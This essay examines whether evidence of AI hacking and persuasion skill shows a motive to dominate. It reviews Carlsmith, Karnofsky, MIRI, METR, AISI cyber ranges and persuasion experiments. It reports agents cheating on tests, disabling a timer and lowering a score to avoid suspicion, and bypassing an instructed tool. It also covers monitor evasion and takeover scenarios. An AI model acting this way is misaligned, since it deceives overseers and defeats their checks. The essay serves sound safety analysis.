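# Capability and motive in arguments that AI will seek to dominate

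## Ability, motive and intent

AI safety researchers have long asked whether AI systems might some day take control of the world from people. Much of the argument now starts from demonstrations that AI systems can break into computer networks and change people's minds in conversation. These demonstrations are evidence of ability, but they may be poor evidence of motive, meaning what a system would be trying to achieve. Some people nevertheless conclude from them that an AI has both the means and the motive to dominate humanity.

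Detectives distinguish between the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. A locksmith has the means to burgle every house in his street, and because he lives there, he has the opportunity most nights. Nobody suspects him just because of this. If one of the houses is burgled, his skill makes him one of the people who could have done it, but the detective still has to find out whether he had a motive, such as debt or a quarrel with the owner.

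The law also distinguishes intent from motive. Intent is what a person set out to bring about by an act, and motive is the reason for wanting it. In common-law countries, a prosecutor must prove intent for most serious crimes but need not prove motive, though a motive helps make the intent believable. A court can do without motive because it is judging a single past act. People who worry about AI are mostly asking what a system will do next, perhaps with far more power than it has now, and motive matters a great deal to that question. For example, a man who broke into a house to take back his own bicycle is less of a danger to the neighbours than a man who did it for money.

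### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A *capability* is what a system can do when it tries or is told to try. A model that can find a flaw in a web server and write a program to exploit it has that capability even if it never uses it. Safety testers often measure *elicited capability*, which is what a system can do when a test instructs it to, often with its safeguards switched off. Suppose a laboratory removes a model's safeguards and tells it to break into a dummy bank, and the model succeeds. The laboratory has learned that the model can do this, but almost nothing about what it does without such an instruction.

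A system's *propensity* to do something is how often it does it, unasked, when it has the chance. An example is the share of runs in which a coding system, asked only to fix a bug, takes a password it finds in a file. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do.

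More capability should never make a system worse at a task. The usual model in test theory reflects this by giving the probability of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the probability changes near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. But a system can fail because it has either too much or too little of a propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product. The resulting curve is hill-shaped, so success is likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

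Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that can count perfectly well but likes red, and has to pick the fuller of two pots of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the liking has to be much stronger. When the researchers raised and lowered the tendencies of six families of language models, estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

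The four tendencies in that experiment were colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, none of which resembles a wish to dominate. Romero and colleagues extend the list to 28 and include a need for power, meaning a tendency to seek personal impact or control. They list separately the value of power, which treats status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. Psychologists distinguish the two in humans, and Romero and colleagues leave open whether the distinction holds for artificial agents. To check their test questions, they had a language model rate each one without seeing its intended level. The ratings came within one level at both ends for 83.2% of the questions. This result is about the questions and is not an estimate of how much need for power any AI system has.

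Even an accurate measure of a system's propensity to do something would not establish its motive. Two systems might each delete a log file in 5% of runs, one to free disk space and the other to hide what it had done.

### Agents, rewards and goals

An *AI agent* is given an objective and works towards it over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Usually, a language model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Such an agent can search the web, run code and send messages for hours without a person approving each step.

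Developers shape much of an agent's behaviour by reinforcement learning. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that the system attempts a task and receives a reward signal, and the training process then modifies the system to do better by that signal. The designer does not specify how to carry out the task. Because training takes a very large number of attempts, developers often use a program to score them, for example by checking whether code passes its tests, and the program rewards only what it measures. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was meant to win a boat race in a video game but was rewarded for in-game points. It learned to steer in circles, collecting points, and did not win the race.

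A sound reward does not guarantee the intended behavior either. In another game, researchers trained a system to gather apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. It kept collecting shields even where there were no monsters.

A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps towards something else. While monsters were around, the shields looked instrumental. Afterwards they looked more like a final goal, or perhaps just a habit, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. Bales and colleagues give a clearer example of a system whose final goal is to prove theorems and which would find money useful for buying computing power. Money and influence help with many projects. The thesis of instrumental convergence starts from this observation and holds that agents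 with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, including power.

A *motive* is a goal that gives a system a reason to act in a certain way. A trading agent that pursues profit has a motive to read a rival firm's email, even if it never does. A system acts with *intent* when it chooses a particular action to bring about an outcome, rather than causing that outcome as a side effect. If the trading agent opens the rival's email to learn its bids and the mail server crashes under the load, the agent intended to learn the bids but not to crash the server. *Takeover*, or domination, means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity. Copies of a model would have achieved it if they ran the power grids and the armies and no government could switch them off.

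### When a machine has a goal

These definitions rely heavily on the word "goal", which raises the question of whether a machine can have one. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) approached this question through a chess computer. An opponent could try to predict its next move by tracing the physical events inside the machine (the physical stance) or by working through its program (the design stance), but against a good program both are hopeless in practice. The opponent does better to work out the most rational move for a player who has the goal of winning and knows the position, and to expect the computer to make it. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. On this account, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. Dennett thought it misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has desires, because the prediction is the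 same whatever we call the things we ascribe to it.

This can look too easy. Dennett (1981) raised the objection himself in *True Believers*, using the example of the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. He answered that the story gives us no prediction we did not already have. A thermostat is a slightly better case, since we can say that it turns on the boiler because it wants the room warmer. But the same device, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank, so little in it makes its "desire" about heat. Dennett also held that, although we can choose whether to adopt the stance, how well it predicts is an objective fact.

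The intentional stance supports attributing a goal to a system only if the goal helps predict what the system does. Saying that a chess program wants to win helps predict its moves, but saying that it also wants to humiliate its opponent adds nothing to the prediction. With people, we start from a standard list of basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort. Dennett was willing to build such a list for creatures on an unknown planet, on the assumption that natural selection had shaped them. Nobody has an equally safe list for a language model, so anyone who takes the stance towards one has to infer its goals from its training, its instructions and its conduct across many situations.

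Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test of intent that applies to one outcome at a time. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been certain to cause the same outcome. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he had been sure of getting the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

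The same test works on a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The enemy king has to capture the queen, which brings the king onto an exposed square, and checkmate follows a few moves later. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the best alternative was a quiet pawn move leading to a draw, the sacrifice is worth 1 and the pawn move ½. We then take the outcomes of the sacrifice one at a time and suppose that each is guaranteed to happen after the pawn move too. The program intended an outcome if guaranteeing it raises the pawn move's value to 1.

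| Outcome guaranteed after the pawn move | Value of the pawn move | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate of the enemy king | 1 | Yes |
| Enemy king on the exposed square | 1 | Yes, as a means to checkmate |
| Loss of the program's own queen | 0 | No |
| Human opponent misses out on a cash prize | ½ | No |

In the third row, the program gave up its queen deliberately, but losing the queen was a side effect of the plan and not one of its aims. If the king had moved onto the exposed square by itself, the program could have kept its queen and still won. The second row shows how the test identifies instrumental goals. Ward and colleagues refine the test for actions with several reasons, where no single reason would have been enough. For example, a donor might give to charity partly to help, partly to look good and partly for the tax deduction. In such cases, they look for the smallest set of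 outcomes that together would make the alternative as good.

An observer usually cannot see how a system values its options, so Ward and colleagues have a second version of the test, in which the observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and watches whether the behaviour changes. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One system had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A system that had trained with coins in varied places changed course.

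GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, was told to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

Ward and colleagues' last example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the remark named it, or that the remark may have led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. This is a general problem with language models, because experimenters often guarantee an outcome by telling the model about it, which can change the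 model's behaviour in other ways. The test also assumes that a system adapts well to changes in its surroundings, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models do so.

### Harm, intent and the wish to rule

When an AI system does damage, people often run three claims together: that it harmed someone, that it meant to do what it did, and that it wants to rule. Suppose an agent has instructions to get the highest possible mark in a security exercise. It breaks into an outside company's server to copy what looks like the answer key, and the company's service goes down for a day. (The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 raises questions of this kind.)

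The outage was harmful whatever the agent intended. To find out what it intended, an experimenter could rerun the exercise with the answer key already in the agent's own folder. If the agent no longer breaks in, it originally broke in to get the key. The experimenter could also rerun the exercise with the company's service set to fail anyway. If the agent still breaks in, the outage was a side effect.

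Showing that an AI wants to rule would take different evidence. It would have to have a goal that control over people would serve, and that goal would have to last beyond the exercise. An agent that kept gathering passwords when it was already assured of the top mark and had no further use for them in the task would at least give reason to suspect such a goal.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) disputes an assumption that could link the second claim to the third, that a system with a goal will pursue anything that helps achieve it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) She thinks the assumption does hold for many systems that consistently maximise a single measure of value. She describes a spectrum with a thermostat at one end and, far along it, a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Systems between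 the two could reliably push towards a result without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines, for example, a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that tidies a house quite well but never looks for new and strange ways to do it. She is not fully reassured, because humans may not be very far along the spectrum and are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

On Ward and colleagues' account, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes it can affect. This helps to explain why a chess program that is ruthless in its game is harmless outside it, since its model of the world contains only a board and pieces. Language-model agents are not limited in this way. Their training text describes governments, passwords and off switches, and their tools give them access to some of these things.

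## The argument from means and motive, premise by premise

The short argument for fearing AI domination is that AI systems can break into computers and manipulate people, so they could take over the world, and therefore they would. The first inference is from having these skills to being able to take over, and the second is from being able to take over to doing it.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. To check this one, imagine a model that can break into any bank and talk almost anyone into almost anything. It handles one request at a time, pursues nothing beyond that request, and runs for at most an hour before its operators wipe its memory. This model has every ability in the premise but will not take over the world, so the short argument is invalid. Its conclusion might still be true for other reasons, but a more impressive hacking demonstration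 would not make the argument valid, because we have already supposed that the model can hack anything.

Anyone who wants the conclusion to follow has to defend at least six premises about some AI system:

1. The abilities are real.
2. They suffice for takeover, even though people (and perhaps other AI systems) would resist.
3. The system has goals that persist beyond one task.
4. Those goals favour takeover, meaning that control over humanity would serve them.
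5. Nothing in the system outweighs them, such as a trained refusal to harm people or a high expected cost of failure.
6. The system will get an opportunity.

If all six premises are true and the system acts on its goals, it will take over. The premises about abilities and opportunity are enough to conclude that it could take over, but concluding that it would do so also requires the premises about goals and restraint. All six must be true of the same system, or of systems that work together. If one model is good at hacking, another is good at persuasion and a third resisted shutdown in an experiment, it doesn't follow that any one system does all three.

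### What would support each premise

Tests and incidents can show that the abilities are real. A test is more convincing if the model has to find the weakness in a real program by itself than if the testers point it to the right file.

No test could show that those abilities suffice for takeover, which means lasting control. An intruder in a power company's network can cause a blackout, but engineers can disconnect the affected machines and run parts of the grid by hand. To judge whether an AI could take lasting control, we would need to know how quickly defenders recover from attacks, how many copies of the system could run at once, and how much of the economy and the armed forces its operators had already connected to it. Exercises with human teams on each side could help with parts of this, but the rest has to come from estimates and argument.

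Behaviour in one task that is useful only in another would be evidence of persistent goals. Suppose an agent fixing a spreadsheet on Monday saves a password it does not need, then uses it on Thursday during an unrelated job. This could be an accident. If the agent did this kind of thing in hundreds of unrelated jobs, always towards the same end, a goal that outlasts the job would be the better explanation.

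Even a lasting goal might not favour takeover. A system that always wanted to keep a library's catalogue accurate would gain very little from commanding an army, except perhaps protection against being switched off. To argue that such goals would still favour takeover, many writers rely on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which the philosopher David Thorstad disputes. Experimenters can also test whether a system accepts an offer of power that would help with its goal.

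A system could have such a goal and still hold back, as a cashier with debts handles thousands of pounds a day without stealing any. To find out whether an AI's restraint is strong enough, testers have to look at cases where breaking a rule would help it reach its goal, nobody seems to be watching and the situation is unlike those in training. Good behaviour under obvious supervision is weak evidence of this restraint, since a system with no scruples would also behave well.

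Opportunity depends mostly on people. Inspectors can check which passwords a company gives its agents, who reads the logs and how quickly staff can shut an agent down.

### Karnofsky's two essays

Holden Karnofsky writes about means and motive separately. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He then asks whether the systems would win.

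One familiar answer is that a superintelligent AI would win by hacking, manipulation and inventing new weapons. Karnofsky thinks systems no cleverer than people could also win, through numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could afterwards run a great many copies of it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming such a system arrives around 2036, he calculates that these computers could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

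One objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that the AI copies could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, and that by then companies might have put AI in charge of many robots and weapons. He admits that his account of how the copies would avoid shutdown is speculative.

The calculation makes a very large population of AIs plausible, if human-level systems arrive at all. But Karnofsky's conclusion that this population could defeat humanity depends on his stipulation that the copies cooperate against people. Without it, several hundred million copies are just a very large workforce. He thinks the mere ability to defeat humanity is reason enough to worry, but he leaves why AIs would attack to another essay.

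*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay by Karnofsky on Cold Takes, assumes that developers train AI by trial and error, push it towards ever more ambitious projects and take no specific measures against the dangers he describes. Karnofsky uses "aim" to mean a state of the world that a system's choices and plans are selected to reach. A system can have an aim in this sense without malice or consciousness.

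His argument starts with mistakes in training. Suppose a human judge marks 1,000 answers from a model and is wrong about 20 of the questions. A model that always answers truthfully gets 980 marks, while one that works out what the judge believes and says that gets all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second model, although the judge wanted the first. Extra checks by a panel of judges would not fix this, because the model could learn what the panel believes.

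Karnofsky then argues that good performance in training reveals little about a system's aims. A capable enough system that wanted money, or paperclips, would do best to look helpful until it had more freedom. Controlling the world would help with most ambitious aims and would stop people from switching the system off. He concedes that control would not help with every aim, and finds this part of his case less convincing than the rest.

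Karnofsky also notes that some people would not take over the world even if they could, because it would feel wrong. He doubts that developers could reliably train the same restraint into an AI, since they can punish only the power grabs they notice.

The second essay therefore covers all the premises about motive, but it depends heavily on the assumption that developers take no countermeasures. Karnofsky chose that assumption as a starting point, to see where training leads by default. Real developers monitor their models and train them against deception, so how far his conclusion applies depends on how well those measures work.

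### Carlsmith's probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith gives a probability for each step of his argument. The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, science or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would affect those plans. The table lists these as "advanced planning systems". Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column gives the running product.

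| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced planning systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
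| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

We can use Carlsmith's probabilities to calculate how far evidence of capability alone should change his estimate. If a demonstration convinced us that advanced planning systems already exist and that companies will certainly deploy them, the first two probabilities would rise to 100%, leaving the product of the other four, which is 9.9%. That is roughly double the original estimate, but it is still low because most of Carlsmith's doubt is about what the systems would do and whether people would stop them. The calculation is slightly too favourable to the sceptic,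 because if the systems arrived decades before 2070, there would be more time for things to go wrong. Carlsmith also says that his estimate would be higher if he took the development of such systems as given.

Carlsmith warns against taking the exact figures seriously. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying many probabilities can also make a conclusion look unlikely just because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that AI could cause even if one of the premises were false.

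Carlsmith does not treat every bad goal as a motive for takeover. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the system is not seeking power over people. It would be seeking such power if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers who tried to take back control.

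He expects advanced planners with bad goals to seek power by default, but he regards this as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a system that never considers such plans, although he suspects this would be hard if the system understands how useful power would be. Short-term goals would also weaken the incentive, because power takes time to acquire and use, but they would not remove it, since a very capable system could do a lot in a short time.

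One of Carlsmith's examples shows how capability can affect motive. Most people never try to build a billion-dollar company, because it takes too much effort and is too unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. They want money equally in both cases, and only the effort and the odds differ. Similarly, greater ability could give an AI a new reason to seek power, if it already had a goal that power would serve. In later work, Carlsmith examines when takeover would serve a system's goals better than cooperation.

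### MIRI's case about superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the case in five points. The first four are that AI will not stop at human-level ability, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethal. The fifth is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this outcome. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction without such a response above 90%.

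MIRI divides its argument into two claims, that a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to take actions that wipe out humanity and that it would be able to. To support the second claim, its researchers ask readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. The researchers acknowledge that experiments would still take time, but they expect fast thinkers to find ways to need fewer of them. They compare a war between a superintelligence and humanity to one between a modern army and an 11th-century army.

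MIRI's argument for motive starts from persistence. Long projects keep running into obstacles, and a system that gives up or gets distracted will not finish them. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever the opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. A superintelligence with the same persistence in the real world would treat people as obstacles if they tried to switch it off or change its goals. MIRI also relies on instrumental convergence to predict that such a system would seek resources and control, whatever its final goal.

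Some of the deaths in this argument would be unintentional. MIRI's researchers say that a superintelligence might build so much machinery that the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. By Ward and colleagues' test of intent, the system would have intended the machinery, and human extinction would be a side effect. A system could therefore destroy humanity without wanting to dominate it, though it would still need goals that required an enormous amount of machinery.

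MIRI does not rely on today's systems having shown such a motive. Its researchers say that tests cannot settle the matter, because a system with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a chance, and a clever system would behave well while it waited. This is a reasonable warning about tests, but it also means that almost no amount of good behaviour would count against MIRI's view. The figure of over 90% rests on theory and the judgement of MIRI's leadership, rather than on multiplying probabilities as Carlsmith does.

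Carlsmith and MIRI differ most over whether developers could get the goals right. Carlsmith thought it quite possible that training would remove most unintended power-seeking by the time advanced planning systems arrived, while MIRI's researchers think the field is nowhere near being able to instil goals reliably. The speed of progress also matters. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The problem* objected that MIRI's case relies on a very fast jump to superintelligence. The commenter thought that if researchers had three years to work with near-human systems first, it would be much harder to say whether takeover was likely.

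### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked a narrower question about systems that already existed. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, considers whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

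METR sorted its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether those actions could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Motive in this sense is closer to propensity, so evidence of it need not show why an agent acted as it did.

The results on means were uneven. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes some of the figures. A METR researcher wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting round Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal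 models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing over four runs.

Most of the evidence on motive comes from models cheating. Once METR had made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. 80,000 Hours notes that companies report much lower rates, because cheating becomes this common only when tasks are very hard or impossible. Some of the cheating was elaborate. A model asked to speed up a program disabled the timer instead. Another obtained the answer key and then made its own answer slightly worse, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious.

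METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and standard tests of propensity, and relied more on incidents, including some the companies had reported to it privately.

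To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, he planned in private notes, and METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had covered those notes too. The most capable models had to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so they could not easily have made such plans without writing them down. The researcher estimated that a rogue model trying to achieve anything significant would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

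METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. In its summary, 80,000 Hours omits "plausibly" and says that the models now have means, motive and opportunity.

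These findings apply to the models of February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact unpublished information about themselves or leave the project without a public announcement. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk.

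### A motive to cheat and a motive to rule

A small rogue deployment is far from a takeover, and the motives for the two could be very different. In one case 80,000 Hours describes, Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem with the help of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but the account it was given had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 acknowledged the instruction but noted that the scoring program checked only the output. It then searched the web for a free AI model and used that instead.

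Agents often have to finish a task before their computing allowance runs out, so extra computing power can help them succeed. 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason a model in 2026 might start a rogue deployment. The motive is real and could lead an agent to break rules and hide what it had done.

An agent with this motive would want only enough computing power to finish the task, and would have no use for any after getting its mark. If someone had topped up the GPT-3.5 account and Opus 4.6 had then stopped looking for other models, that would suggest that it wanted the computing power only for the task. Taking over the world would be a poor way to pass a programming test, because it would take far longer than the test and probably fail, and any sign of the attempt could lose the agent its mark.

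Score-seeking could still become a lasting reason for a system to control whoever or whatever awards its marks, if training gave it the goal of getting high marks in every future task. Karnofsky gives a similar example, an AI that aims at "digital representations of human approval". He also worries that developers who punish the cheating they catch may teach models to cheat undetected.

Cheating shows that training can produce behaviour the developers did not want, and that instructions sometimes fail to prevent it. But it hardly helps us distinguish a system that wants only today's mark from one that wants control over all future marks, because both would cheat. A better test would make the two goals conflict. Suppose an agent could either pass today's task or fail it and keep a hidden server running until next month. An agent that cared only about today's mark would pass. One that repeatedly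 chose to fail so that it could keep the server would show a goal that lasted beyond the task and involved computing power.

METR found nothing like this outside artificial scenarios. The agents it studied were bad at hiding what they did, so if they had often sacrificed tasks for long-term power, METR would probably have seen signs of it in the incidents it collected. This is some evidence that those agents had no such motive, but it is weaker evidence about later models, which may be better at concealment.

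The table compares what the four sets of authors offer for each premise.

| Premise | Karnofsky | Carlsmith | MIRI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The abilities are real | Assumes that human-level AI will arrive | Forecasts a 65% chance of advanced planning systems by 2070 | Argues that progress will not stop at human level | Tested internal models; found strong engineering and weak strategy |
| They suffice for takeover | Estimates several hundred million copies and describes how they could win | Gives 40% for harmful power-seeking growing into disempowerment | Argues from speed of thought and better technology | Found that agents could not make rogue deployments highly robust |
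| Goals persist beyond one task | Expects training for ambitious projects to produce open-ended aims | Expects useful systems to plan; notes that short-term goals would weaken the case | Argues that long projects require persistence | Found cheating that served the current task |
| Those goals favour takeover | Argues that control helps with most aims, with some doubt | Expects bad goals to lead to power-seeking by default, as an empirical claim | Argues that resources and control help with nearly any goal | Knew of no egregious bids for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
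| Nothing outweighs them | Doubts that developers can reliably train in scruples | Thinks training might remove most unintended power-seeking | Argues that training changes behaviour without instilling the right goals | Found that agents often overstepped limits on hard tasks, which is weak evidence about takeover |
| There is an opportunity | Expects companies to spread AI through the economy | Expects strong incentives to deploy, even at some risk | Expects developers to give AI the access that makes it useful | Examined monitoring at four companies and tested it inside one |

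## What tests of hacking and persuasion show

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. Its researchers build *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks, and tell a model to break into them.

One range, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had given it network access and explicitly directed it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and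 there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of expert human work. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI couldn't say by how much, because only six of its tasks were eight hours or longer and the two models solved nearly all of them.

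AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a security company helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The builders added automated protection and did not plant a route in. They gave each model one objective, to gain administrative control of the research department's systems, and left it to work out how.

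AISI spent five months building its cybersecurity range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that a technical fault cut one more short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

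AISI made the task easier than a real attack in several ways, not all of them deliberate. It switched off the models' safeguards, and some of the network's protections because they did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models start further inside the network than the researchers intended, though still without a login. No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help.

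### Persuasion in text conversations

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human or AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

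The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that this worked best. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
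| 87 of the best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

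The AI seems to have won by producing a lot of information quickly. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It then made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

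In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a donation would achieve. Claude competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude by 21.3p.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

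### From a test to lasting control

These results leave little doubt that AI systems can hack and persuade. The means premise also requires these abilities to be enough to take over despite human resistance, and there is much less evidence for that.

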